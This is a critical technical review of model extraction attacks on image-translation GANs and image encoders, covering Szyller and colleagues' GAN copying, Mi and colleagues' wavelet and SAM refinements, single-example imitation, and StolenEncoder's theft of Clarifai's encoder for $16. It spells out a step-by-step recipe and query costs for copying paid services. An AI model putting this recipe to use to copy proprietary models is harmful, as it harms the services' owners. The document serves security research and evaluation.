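Pix2Pix, a standard translation GAN, learns from matched pairs, such as a satellite photograph $x$ and a map $y$ of the same place. Its discriminator looks at the input and the output together and judges both whether the output looks real and whether it fits the input. Leaving out the random noise that the generator also receives, the training objective is

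$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\log D(x,y) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log\big(1 - D(x,G(x))\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\lVert y - G(x)\rVert_1$$

The last term adds up the absolute differences between the generated pixels and the right ones, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

For many tasks no such pairs exist, because Monet never painted the landscape in a given customer's photograph. CycleGAN gets by with two unmatched piles, one of photographs and one of paintings. It trains a generator $G_1$ from photographs to paintings and a generator $G_2$ back again, each with its own discriminator, and adds a penalty on the round trip:

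$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert G_2(G_1(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert G_1(G_2(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

The owner of a photo-to-Monet service has to train its model under a much looser constraint than a correct output for every input. But a thief who sends the service 10,000 photographs receives 10,000 matching Monet-style images and can train a Pix2Pix model on the pairs.

### Monets, anime faces and enlarged photographs

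In *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021) built the first published attack on image translation around this advantage. Their attacker knows what the service does and picks a suitable network, but does not know the victim model's architecture or training data. In the style-transfer tasks, the attacker also never sees the paintings or anime drawings from which the victim model learned its style, and these are the data the owner would most want to protect. The copy needs to do the job about as well as the original but does not have to replicate it exactly.

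For the Monet task, the victim was a CycleGAN, which the attacker queried with 14,034 photographs of landscapes and cities. For the anime task, the victim was UGATIT, a model related to CycleGAN and used by a public selfie website. The website's terms restrict scraping and reverse engineering, so Szyller and colleagues did not attack it. They trained their own victim on the 3,400 selfies and 3,400 anime faces that UGATIT's developers had disclosed, then queried it with 162,770 celebrity photographs. Both copies were Pix2Pix models. The table gives the FIDs, averaged over five runs.

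| Task | Test inputs | Victim to real paintings or anime | Copy to victim | Copy to real paintings or anime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 751 photographs from the victim's own collection | 58.05 | 42.86 | 61.62 |
| Monet | 4,319 other landscapes | 49.59 | 15.38 | 53.99 |
| Anime | 100 selfies from the victim's own collection | 69.02 | 106.63 | 108.68 |
| Anime | 13,233 other faces | 56.06 | 19.67 | 69.42 |

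The Monet copy comes within about 4 points of its victim on both test sets. The anime copy does badly on the 100 selfies and much better on the 13,233 other faces. Part of this gap is probably FID's sample-size bias, since 100 pictures are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. The attacker's celebrity photographs may also resemble the other faces more than they resemble the victim's selfies. The two explanations can't be separated with these figures.

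For super-resolution, the victim was SRGAN, trained on 800 photographs, and the copy was a similar network called SRResNet, trained on 2,650 queries. Every test image has a high-resolution original, so Szyller and colleagues could compare pictures pixel by pixel. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary 8-bit images is $20\log_{10}(255/\text{RMSE})$ decibels, where RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and 6 more decibels halve the error. The copy's PSNR against the victim was 24.74 on one test set and 20.64 on the other, which means typical differences of roughly 15 and 24 brightness levels out of 255. The victim's own PSNR against the originals was 24.67 and 22.59, so on the second set the copy differed more from the victim than the victim did from the originals. Szyller and colleagues call this attack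 effective, which seems generous, especially since they don't compare the copy with ordinary bicubic enlargement, which needs no stolen model.

They also asked 125 people to rate style transfers from 1 to 5 for how much they looked like a Monet of the scene or an anime version of the person. Each task had 20 examples, half from the victim and half from the copy. In the anime task the victim averaged 3.11 and the copy 3.08, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the Monet task the averages were 3.20 and 2.91, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-8}$).

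Szyller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people saw both copies as equivalent to the models they were copied from. Their equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, which they set at 0.3 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale. The Monet copy passes only if the margin is at least 0.38 points, so the result depends on how much loss of quality one is willing to ignore. Nobody rated untouched photographs either, so it is hard to know how good a score of 3 is.

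The ratings show a problem with FID. The Monet copy had a better FID than the anime copy but did worse in the human ratings.

The attacker could also have used fewer queries for the Monet and anime copies. The Monet copy stopped improving at 75% of its query set, about 10,500 photographs, and the anime copy at about half, some 81,000, but the super-resolution copy was still improving at 100%. Below those plateaus, training on mirrored copies of the pictures improved the FID by 5 or 6% without extra queries. Cutting random pieces out of the images hurt the anime copy by 15 to 20% but barely affected the Monet one. Szyller and colleagues suggest this is because a Monet's brushwork is the same all over the canvas, whereas drawing an anime face requires seeing the whole face.

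### Horses in the wild and horses in bronze

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation*, studied attacks in which the attacker's pictures differ from the victim model's secret training pictures. Their main example is a CycleGAN that turns horses into zebras and was trained mostly on photographs of horses in the wild. The attacker's 2,623 horse pictures came from a public collection that also includes sculptures and paintings of horses, and the victim model fails to turn some of these into zebras. The attacker's model is still trained on these failures as if they were correct.

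A thief copying a classifier can try to use the victim's answers to choose better queries. If the victim's label changes between two similar pictures, its decision boundary runs between them, and further queries nearby will be informative. Probabilities help even more, since they show how close a picture lies to the boundary. An image-translation model returns only a picture, and the thief can't tell how much the copy has learned from it about the victim. Mi and colleagues therefore change how they train the copy, instead of trying to choose better queries.

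If the thief wants a copy that behaves exactly like the victim model, the failed zebras are not noise, because the copy should fail on bronze horses too. They do harm only if the copy is meant to make good zebras, or if it is tested only on ordinary horses, as it was here.

Mi and colleagues measure these two aims separately. "Capability" is the distance between the copy's images and real images of the target kind, such as zebras. "Fidelity" is the distance between the copy's images and the victim's. This use of "fidelity" matches Hu and Pang's conference version but is the reverse of their preprint's.

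### A penalty on detail and a search for flat ground

The first change to training concerns fine detail, which GANs reproduce less well than broad shapes and colours. A discrete wavelet transform splits an image into four smaller ones. In the simplest version, each 2 × 2 block of pixels contributes its scaled average to the first, called LL, and its differences between rows, between columns and along the diagonals to the other three, called LH, HL and HH. Those three hold the edges and texture. Write $\Psi_p^H$ for the detail images after $p$ rounds of splitting, $V(x)$ for the victim's output and $A(x)$ for the copy's. The penalty is the average absolute difference between the two sets of detail images:

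$$L_w = \mathbb{E}_x \big\lVert \Psi_p^H(A(x)) - \Psi_p^H(V(x)) \big\rVert_1$$

The copy then trains on $L = L_o + \alpha L_w$, where $L_o$ is the ordinary loss of Pix2Pix or CycleGAN and $L_w$ is the wavelet term. Mi and colleagues set $p$ to 2 and raised $\alpha$ gradually, to 0.15 for style transfer and 0.25 for super-resolution, to keep the wavelet term from dominating the loss. Pix2Pix already penalises every wrong pixel, so the wavelet term mainly gives more weight to errors in detail when copying that model.

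The second change is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L(w)$. SAM also demands that the loss stay low when the weights change slightly, in the hope that such a solution depends less on the quirks of one training set. It defines sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, $\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)$, and minimises the sum of loss and sharpness. The two $L(w)$ terms cancel, which leaves

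$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

Each update takes two steps. The program first moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2}$$

It then computes the gradient at $w+\epsilon$ and applies it to the original weights, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon)$, with a learning rate $\eta$. This roughly doubles the computation but needs no extra queries. Mi and colleagues apply it to each generator and each discriminator in turn, with $\rho$ at 0.05 for style transfer and 0.03 for super-resolution. Their printed formulas for the discriminator step uphill both to find $\epsilon$ and to update the weights. One of the two signs must be a mistake, because the discriminator maximises its objective and so its worst nearby weights lie downhill.

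### How much the changes helped

The baseline, labelled "plain" below, is Mi and colleagues' own run of the attack by Szyller and colleagues. The figures are FIDs. The victim's FID against the target images was 63.08 for zebras and 109.78 for Van Gogh.

| Task | Training of the copy | Queries | Copy to target images | Copy to victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra | plain | 2,623 | 115.09 | 75.65 |
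| Horse to zebra | wavelet penalty only | 2,623 | 100.69 | 68.01 |
| Horse to zebra | SAM only | 2,623 | 104.04 | 70.72 |
| Horse to zebra | both | 2,623 | 82.63 | 57.87 |
| Horse to zebra | plain | 5,372 | 86.88 | 59.96 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | plain | 2,000 | 112.31 | 59.83 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | both | 2,000 | 110.00 | 59.09 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | plain | 4,000 | 120.55 | 64.27 |

On the horse task, the two changes together bring a large gain, more than the sum of their separate gains. But the plain attack comes close to the same result with twice the queries, so the new training saves the attacker about 2,700 queries. On the Van Gogh task, the new training improves the copy by only 2 points. The plain copy was already within 3 points of its victim, and doubling its queries made it 8 points worse, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are larger than the improvement.

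The super-resolution victim was Real-ESRGAN, a public model trained on photographs, and the attacker queried it with 2,000 frames from anime films. The copy's PSNR against the victim was 27.89 with the plain attack and 29.73 with the new method, which cut the typical error from about 10 brightness levels to about 8. A second table gives 29.88 for what looks like the same experiment, also with 2,000 queries. The tables differ more on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference on which lower is closer, with 0.141 in one and 0.077 in the other. The plain attack scored 0.080 with 4,000 queries, so it isn't clear that the new method is better on this measure by a useful margin.

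The comparison may also favour the new method because the baseline may have been unable to use the pairs of inputs and outputs. For super-resolution, Mi and colleagues based the copy on CycleGAN, which ignores this pairing. In the zebra experiment, the baseline was the same design without the two changes. If the same was true here, the baseline could not use the pairs that made the original attack work, while the new method could use them through its wavelet penalty.

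Mi and colleagues attribute the gains to reducing the effect of mismatched images, but they never vary the mismatch. Sharper detail and flatter solutions could help a copy trained on perfectly matched horse images just as much. Attacking the same victim with only wild horse images would have settled the question.

### Commercial services and their prices

Mi and colleagues also copied three cartoon filters on two commercial platforms, sending 2,000 pictures to each filter. For all three filters, their copies came closer to the service's outputs than the plain attack did. They could measure only this closeness, using 150 or 200 test pictures per filter. The remaining distances were about as large as for the copied zebra model. These copies probably pass for a similar product, but a customer comparing the outputs side by side could tell them apart.

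Image translation costs much more than classification. In the price lists that Mi and colleagues collected, translating one image cost between $0.0064 and $0.09, while classifying one cost between $0.00029 and $0.0015. Baidu sells both, and its cheapest translation cost about 15 times as much as its most expensive classification. Higher prices make an attack more expensive, but they also make the stolen model more valuable. At these rates, two thousand queries would cost between $13 and $180, and after that the thief can translate images while paying only for electricity.

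Szyller and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost $1,250 for the anime model, $160 for the Monet model and $50 for super-resolution, using OpenAI's price of $0.016 for a 256 × 256 image. They call these upper bounds because OpenAI's model was much bigger than the ones they copied, but 80,000 anime queries would cost $7,200 at $0.09 an image. That is still much less than many companies would spend to collect the data and train such a model themselves.

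### A single published example

For some models, 2,000 queries are far more than necessary. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, trained each copy on one input image and its output, taken from a company's website or a figure in a journal article. The copy learns to minimise the squared difference between its output and the published one. They copied commercial software that finds tumours and cell nuclei in microscope images, and published models that show how a tissue sample would look under a different stain. On images held back for testing, every copy's PSNR against the original was above 31 dB.

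One image is enough to copy many of these models because each output pixel depends almost entirely on a small patch of the input around it. For the denoising models that Spingarn and Michaeli examined, that patch is no larger than 50 × 50 pixels. A 512 × 512 image contains over 200,000 overlapping patches of that size, and each serves as a training example. A model trained from scratch on the same few images did much worse than the copy because, here too, a trained network's outputs are easier to learn than real data.

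Copying a victim from a single example works well if every image has the same kind of damage, such as one fixed level of noise. It often fails if the victim must first identify the damage in each picture, because one example shows only one kind of repair. Victims trained with a discriminator are also harder to copy. In one controlled test, the same network scored 34.56 as a victim when trained on squared error and 28.56 when trained with Pix2Pix's adversarial loss. Spingarn and Michaeli suspect that adversarial training makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, so a copy needs more examples. This would also fit the trouble GAN copies have with fine detail.

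From one 512 × 512 example, they trained a copy of an SRGAN that reached a PSNR of 38.10 against the victim, or 33.95 in the harder case where the blurring varied between images. Szyller and colleagues had earlier reached 24.74 with 2,650 queries to their SRGAN. The comparison is rough because the exact victim and the copy's training differed, but a gap of 9 decibels or more suggests that the earlier copy fell far short of what its data allowed. Anime faces differ because a copy that must see a whole face to redraw it gets only one example from each picture.

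### Editing and restoration services since 2025

The same attack applies in principle to newer editing services, which take an instruction along with the picture. Most published work on them, like *Echo-4o*, tries to build a better open model and doesn't measure how closely that model matches the closed one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M*, used OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remake the output pictures in three existing image-editing datasets, then fine-tuned open models on the result. Their cleanest experiment kept the original instructions and input pictures and replaced only the outputs. The open model Flux scored 4.93 on a test of English editing instructions after training on the original outputs and 5.98 after training on OpenAI's. Their best model, built on a stronger version of Flux, scored 7.24, compared with 6.26 for that version without the training and 7.49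 for GPT-4o. They had also given this model a different component for reading instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to the data alone.

The new model's average score is close to GPT-4o's, but their scores for individual kinds of edit are quite different. The new model scored 5.45 to GPT-4o's 8.45 at changing text in a picture, and 7.75 to 5.41 at changing how something moves. A faithful copy would share the original's strengths and weaknesses, so the close averages don't show that the new model is a near-perfect copy.

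These projects also show a practical way to tell good outputs from bad ones, which is to inspect them. Song, Liu and Shou (2025), in *OmniConsistency*, had GPT-4o redraw photographs in 22 styles. Annotators reviewed more than 5,000 pairs and discarded those where GPT-4o had altered a person's age, sex, skin tone or pose. The remaining 2,600 were enough to train an add-on for Flux that changes a photograph's style while preserving its content, and they describe the results as comparable to GPT-4o's. Other projects use a model to do the checking. *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025), a public collection of edits made with Google's Nano Banana image editor, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to verify the results. OmniEdit, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, took outputs from several specialised editing models and kept those that GPT-4o scored best. Such a check would probably also remove failed zebra images.

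Restoration models are trained on pairs in the same way. In *RealRestorer*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected damaged photographs from the web and used high-performing image generators to produce clean versions. They trained an open editor on artificial damage first, then fine-tuned it on these pairs. They checked automatically whether the generators had changed a picture's content, and reviewed a subset by hand. They don't name the generators, so we can't tell whose model, if anyone's, they were copying.

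*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) finds that open image editors match some closed ones on basic edits but trail on edits that need knowledge of the world, where Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 3.89 and the open Qwen-Image-Edit 1.74. The benchmark doesn't test copying, and the gap may have many causes. But a model trained on a few thousand or even a million finished pictures may well learn what good edits look like without gaining the knowledge needed to choose them.

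## StolenEncoder, an attack that copies an encoder from its feature vectors

An attacker who queries an encoder gets matched pairs of inputs and outputs, as with image translation, but each output is a list of 512 or more numbers. StolenEncoder, published in 2022, uses these pairs to copy the encoder. The attack needs one query per picture and no knowledge of how the owner trained the encoder, and it copied Clarifai's paid encoder for $16. The method is simple to describe, but it is harder to establish whether the copies have the "similar functionality" that Liu and colleagues claim.

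### Matching vectors, then matching them on altered pictures

Let $f_v$ be the victim, $f_c$ the copy and $Q$ a query set of $n$ images. The attacker sends each image to the victim once, stores the vector that comes back, and trains the copy to minimise

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in Q} d\big(f_v(x),\, f_c(x)\big)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two vectors, by default the ordinary Euclidean distance. This is the usual way to copy a classifier, with the vector in place of the label. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same loss as the definition of an imitation attack on services that sell vectors for texts. Other researchers were copying image encoders at the same time. *Can't Steal?* (2022), from the same month as StolenEncoder, also presents itself as the first study of the problem.

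Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has few images, since anyone with millions of them and the computers to match could train an encoder without stealing one. Their copy is a ResNet-34, a network with 21.3 million weights, which could fit a few thousand vectors without learning how the victim treats other pictures. Self-supervised training makes a small collection go further by altering its images, so Liu and colleagues do the same. Let $a(x)$ be a randomly altered version of $x$. By default it may be mirrored, shifted in colour or turned grey. The copy should match the victim on these pictures too:

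$$L_2' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in Q} d\big(f_v(a(x)),\, f_c(a(x))\big)$$

The attacker then minimises $L_1 + \lambda L_2'$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered pictures.

This version is expensive because each pass through the query set, called an epoch, makes a new altered version of every image, and the attacker has to buy a feature vector for each one. Training for $e$ epochs therefore requires $e \times n$ queries on top of the first $n$. With 2,500 images and 100 epochs, the total is $101 \times 2{,}500 = 252{,}500$ queries.

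Liu and colleagues avoid the extra queries with an approximation. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give nearly the same vector to a picture and its altered version, so $f_v(a(x)) \approx f_v(x)$, and the attacker has already paid for $f_v(x)$. Putting it in place of the missing vector gives

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in Q} d\big(f_v(x),\, f_c(a(x))\big)$$

and the final objective is

$$\min_{f_c}\; L_1 + \lambda L_2$$

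The whole attack then takes these steps:

1. Send each of the $n$ images to the service once and store its vector.
2. Start the copy with random weights.
3. Take a batch of 64 images and make a new altered version of each.
4. Run the originals and the altered versions through the copy, and measure how far each output lies from the stored vector of the original.
5. Adjust the copy's weights to reduce $L_1 + \lambda L_2$, with $\lambda = 20$.
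6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the copy has seen every image 100 times.

After step 1 the attacker never contacts the service again.

### An objective that a perfect copy would fail

The approximation changes what the copy learns. If the copy were identical to the victim, $L_1$ and $L_2'$ would both be zero, but $L_2$ would not be, unless the victim ignored the alterations completely. With $\lambda$ at 20, if the victim's vectors for a photograph and its grey version were a distance of 1 apart, a perfect copy would incur a loss of 20 whenever the grey version came up in training, while a copy that gave both pictures the colour photograph's vector would incur none. The altered pictures carry 20 of the 21 units of weight, so the objective pushes the copy to ignore alterations more thoroughly than the victim does. That may be harmless or even useful for many downstream tasks, but it makes the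 copy less like the victim.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, doubt that the approximation holds for a thief's pictures, because the victim learned to ignore alterations on different pictures. They made 500 cropped and altered versions of each of five images, ran them through an encoder and plotted the vectors. Some vectors lay far from the others of the same image. Five images are weak evidence, and cropping changes what a picture shows far more than mirroring does. Liu and colleagues leave cropping out of their default alterations. When they tested alterations singly, cropping helped least, with a downstream accuracy of 74.82% against 78.47% for colour shifts, which is consistent with Wu and Ma's doubt.

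### What 2,500 queries bought

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the victim, a ResNet-18, with SimCLR on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. They took the query set from ImageNet. The downstream task was to classify the 43 kinds of German traffic sign in GTSRB, and a classifier built on the victim scored 80.67%.

| How the attacker gets an encoder | Accuracy, 1,500 images | Queries | Accuracy, 2,500 images | Queries |
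|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on the query set, without the victim | 66.42% | 0 | 71.40% | 0 |
| Vectors of the original images only | 44.47% | 1,500 | 51.50% | 2,500 |
| New queries for every altered image | 76.71% | 151,500 | 79.11% | 252,500 |
| StolenEncoder | 77.73% | 1,500 | 79.17% | 2,500 |

Reusing the stored vectors caused no measurable loss. The difference between 79.17% and 79.11% is not meaningful, since Liu and colleagues elsewhere report 79.43% for what appears to be the same StolenEncoder run. At the $3.20 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai charged, the full set of queries would cost $808 and the reduced set $8.

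An attacker who ignored the victim and trained an encoder on the same 2,500 photographs reached 71.40% accuracy, which is 89% of the victim's (first row of the table). StolenEncoder reached 98% of the victim's accuracy, the measure by which Liu and colleagues judge the attack. That measure credits the theft with accuracy the attacker could have had without it. Compared with the encoder trained without the victim, StolenEncoder gained about 8 percentage points and closed most of the 9-point gap to the victim, which is still a good return on $8.

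The second row is puzzling because paying for vectors and matching them directly did far worse than using no vectors at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that the altered images improve the copy, but their test of single alterations suggests that something else may also be involved. Mirroring alone raised the accuracy from 51.50% to 76.86%, although it creates only one new version of each picture.

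The size of the training steps may explain part of this. The algorithm as printed subtracts the learning rate times the gradient of the loss, so dropping a term with a weight of 20 also makes each step far smaller. With a tenth of the learning rate, the full method's accuracy fell from 79.43% to 72.22%, and after only 10 epochs it was 51.11%, almost exactly the figure for matching without alterations. Plain matching may therefore not have finished training, but alterations do seem to help in themselves. Wu and colleagues re-ran both methods on a similar victim, apparently with Adam, an optimiser whose steps hardly depend on the scale of the loss. Plain matching gave a copy with 20% of the victim's accuracy on traffic signs, and StolenEncoder gave one with 64%.

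Liu and colleagues also tried ordinary distillation, in which the attacker treats the numbers in the vector as classifier scores and trains the copy to match the resulting probabilities. The copy's accuracy was 9.54%. They attributed the failure to using a loss designed for classifiers.

### Unknown data, architecture and distance

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the source of the query images made little difference. The copy of the CIFAR10 victim scored 78.81% on traffic signs when the queries were a sample of the victim's training images, 78.84% when they were other images from the same collection, and 79.43% when they came from ImageNet. For a victim trained on Food101, a collection of food photographs, the three figures were 78.20%, 77.95% and 78.12%.

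ImageNet is a favorable choice for a set of "different" images, however, because it covers a thousand kinds of things. Narrower query sets did worse when Wu and colleagues tried their own attack with 2,500 images per set. The copy scored 62.75% on traffic signs when the queries were varied photographs, 54.84% when they were traffic signs, and 42.00% when they were only house numbers. Variety therefore seems to matter more than resemblance to the victim's data or even to the downstream task, and varied photographs are easy to find.

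Liu and colleagues also copied seven designs of victim with the same ResNet-34. Here are the accuracies on traffic signs for the victims trained on CIFAR10:

| Victim's design | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.58% | 76.76% |
| DenseNet-121 | 59.78% | 61.69% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 45.60% | 49.79% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 42.68% | 48.52% |
| MobileNetV2 | 38.75% | 47.26% |
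| VGG-19 | 26.88% | 41.69% |

The copies score close to their victims or above them, and Liu and colleagues take this as success against every design. But the last five victims are poor encoders. The attacker would have no reason to steal them, because the encoder it could train alone scores 71.40%, higher than all five victims and their copies. The table supports only the narrower claim that a strong copy can match a strong victim of a different design. Liu and colleagues found that a weak copy could not do this when they used a MobileNetV2 to copy a ResNet-34.

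The attack also worked on victims trained with MoCo, another contrastive method. The copies scored between 78.41% and 83.50%, and the victims scored between 78.92% and 81.97%.

The choice of distance made a bigger difference. On the CIFAR10 victim, the copy reached 79.43% with Euclidean distance, 74.52% with the sum of absolute differences and 61.07% with cosine distance. Liu and colleagues explain that cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so the loss can be at its minimum even when the vectors differ substantially in length.

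That is true, but it may not explain the result. Wu and colleagues found the opposite order when they trained copies on averaged vectors. Cosine similarity led to 55.53% on traffic signs, and squared error to 32.79%. Cosine distance also stays within a small fixed range, whereas the Euclidean distance between long vectors can be large, so the two distances give training steps of different sizes under the same settings. An attacker should probably try several distances, which requires no extra queries because the vectors are already stored.

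### Encoders from Google, OpenAI and Clarifai

After attacking small networks they had trained themselves, Liu and colleagues attacked three encoders made by companies. Google trained the first with SimCLR on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. The second was the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. Both are public, and Liu and colleagues used them as stand-ins for encoders that companies may keep private in future. The third, Clarifai's General Embedding encoder, was a commercial service whose architecture, training data and training method are secret. Liu and colleagues told Clarifai that its encoder was vulnerable.

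The queries came from STL10, a collection of 113,000 photographs. The attack used 64,058 of them on Google's encoder, all of them on CLIP and 5,000 on Clarifai. STL10's makers took its pictures from the ImageNet database, so Google's encoder may have trained on some of the queries, although Liu and colleagues call STL10 a different source from ImageNet. The attacks on CLIP and Clarifai are better evidence about an attacker who lacks the owner's data.

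| Victim | | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ImageNet encoder | victim | 98.18% | 91.49% | 72.73% | 75.29% |
| | copy | 98.70% | 89.91% | 78.56% | 76.96% |
| CLIP | victim | 98.66% | 90.37% | 70.87% | 80.46% |
| | copy | 96.56% | 84.75% | 71.27% | 74.50% |
| Clarifai | victim | 97.39% | 89.57% | 67.21% | 61.00% |
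| | copy | 97.04% | 88.15% | 68.42% | 58.16% |

The copy of Clarifai's encoder is arguably the most realistic theft, because the attackers knew nothing about the victim encoder and paid the ordinary price. The copy stays within 3 points of the original on every task. However, the experiment lacks the earlier one's comparison with an encoder trained on the same photographs, here 5,000, without the victim's help. On traffic signs, the encoder that Liu and colleagues trained on 2,500 photographs without a victim's help scored 71.40%, 10 points higher than Clarifai's. The comparison is rough because the image sizes may have differed, but it suggests that the attackers would have done better on this task without copying Clarifai's encoder, and that the task is a poor guide to why anyone pays for Clarifai's vectors.

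Of the encoders StolenEncoder copied, CLIP lost the most accuracy. The copy misread 25.50% of traffic signs, compared with 19.54% for CLIP. That is almost a third more mistakes, even though the copy's 74.50% accuracy was 93% of CLIP's. On clothing, the error rate rose from 9.63% to 15.25%.

One reason may be the approximation behind the second loss. Liu and colleagues trained the copy to treat colour and grey versions of a picture alike, although colour matters on a traffic sign. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, with random crops as the only alteration. That training does not require the same vector for a photograph and its grey version, and a caption may well mention a colour. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives direct evidence that such training does not guarantee similar vectors for altered versions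 of a picture. It reports a failed attempt to find duplicate images by comparing the model's vectors. Versions of one picture with fur or stripes, resized by different methods, could have surprisingly low similarity. Liu and colleagues conclude from their attack on CLIP that the method works even if its alterations have no overlap with the victim's, though it works less well there than on the SimCLR encoder.

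CLIP's 400 million training pairs are another possible reason. CLIP was trained on more than 3,000 times as many images as the attacker sent it, and the copy may have lost more on other tasks than the few points it lost on the four tested.

### The bill

The $931.60 that Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai for their downstream classifiers follows from the price per query and the size of the four collections, because a customer sends each image once:

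| Collection | Images for training and testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | $224.00 |
| FashionMNIST | 70,000 | $224.00 |
| SVHN | 99,289 | $317.72 |
| GTSRB | 51,839 | $165.88 |
| All four | 291,128 | $931.61 |
| Query set for the copy | 5,000 | $16.00 |

An attacker who wants all four tasks saves 98% of the cost. Most customers have only one task, and for traffic signs alone the saving is $150. The attacker also avoids the fee for every later picture, so the copy recovers its cost after 5,000 pictures. Liu and colleagues mention a second way to profit, which is to offer the copy as a rival service. Even the largest query set in these experiments, the 113,000 pictures sent to CLIP, would have cost only $361.60 at Clarifai's price.

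The attack is also hard for the owner to notice, because the attacker sent a tenth as many images as a customer building the traffic-sign classifier. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that alter the vectors before the service returns them, and judged them all insufficient.

Copying an encoder with StolenEncoder takes far less computing time than training one, but the figures from Liu and colleagues overstate the difference. They report that CLIP took 255,744 hours to train on V100 graphics cards, and that its copy took 53.9 hours on one Quadro RTX 6000. By these figures, training took about 4,700 times as long as copying. The training figure is the product of 592 cards, 18 days and 24 hours, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives for RN50x64, the largest of CLIP's ResNet models. The experiment copied a modified ResNet-50 with 1,024 outputs,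 which matches the smallest. The name RN50x64 indicates roughly 64 times the computation of a ResNet-50. If training time shrinks in proportion, the copied model took about 4,000 hours to train, about 75 times as long as the copy.

For Google's encoder, the error is in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues give 192 hours for the original training on a TPU v3, Google's own AI chip, and 30.4 hours for the copy. The 192 probably comes from a remark by Chen and colleagues that 128 TPU cores need about 1.5 hours for 100 epochs, but SimCLR normally trains for longer. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) measured 40 hours on 64 V100 cards for 1,000 epochs, or 2,560 card-hours. If Google's encoder was also trained for 1,000 epochs, copying it took about 84 times less computing time than training it.

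The estimated saving is a factor of 75 to 85 for both encoders, though the estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Liu and colleagues measured a factor of about 100 with their own small victims. Their CIFAR10 victim took 12.5 hours to train and its copy took 7 minutes. Most of this difference arises because the copy trained on 5% as many images for a tenth as many epochs, so it processed a two-hundredth as many images in total, although with a larger network.

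The copy of Clarifai's encoder took 0.1 hours, but at the speed of the other two copies, 5,000 images would have taken about 2.4 hours. The most likely explanation is that this copy trained on much smaller pictures. If so, it could hardly replace a service that customers use for detailed photographs.

### How similar the copies are

Liu and colleagues infer similar functionality from accuracy on four tasks. Three of these use pictures of digits or clothes, and the images in all four fit into 32 × 32 pixels. MNIST in particular can't separate a good encoder from a mediocre one, so matching the victim's accuracy on it is weak evidence that a copy works as well. In the tests that OpenAI ran for CLIP on dozens of encoders, from small ones to the best available, linear classifiers scored between about 97% and 99% on MNIST, but between about 50% and 91% at telling car models apart.

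The downstream classifier made the tests even easier. Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, for 500 epochs, whereas most researchers train a single linear layer. A network of that size can reorganise the vectors it receives and make up for some of an encoder's faults.

Harder tasks gave worse results in the re-run by Wu and colleagues, who used linear classifiers and, again, 2,500 queries to a victim trained on CIFAR10. Here is the accuracy of StolenEncoder's copy as a share of the victim's:

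| Task | Copy's share of the victim's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.76% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 95.91% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.01% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR100) | 68.78% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 63.70% |
| 200 species of bird (CUB-200) | 44.58% |
| 101 dishes (Food101) | 40.04% |

These numbers come from researchers presenting a better attack, and rivals seldom tune a baseline as carefully as its inventors did. The copy was also a smaller network, a ResNet-18. On traffic signs, the one hard task that both groups tested, the re-run got 64% and the original got 98%. Shorter training of the downstream classifier doesn't fully explain the gap, because Liu and colleagues' copy still had 95% of the victim's accuracy when they trained the classifier for only 100 epochs. Whatever the cause, the original result depends on details of the setup that an attacker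 may not get right, and the drop on birds and dishes is in the expected direction. An encoder is worth paying for on tasks like these, where a customer has few labelled pictures and needs fine distinctions.

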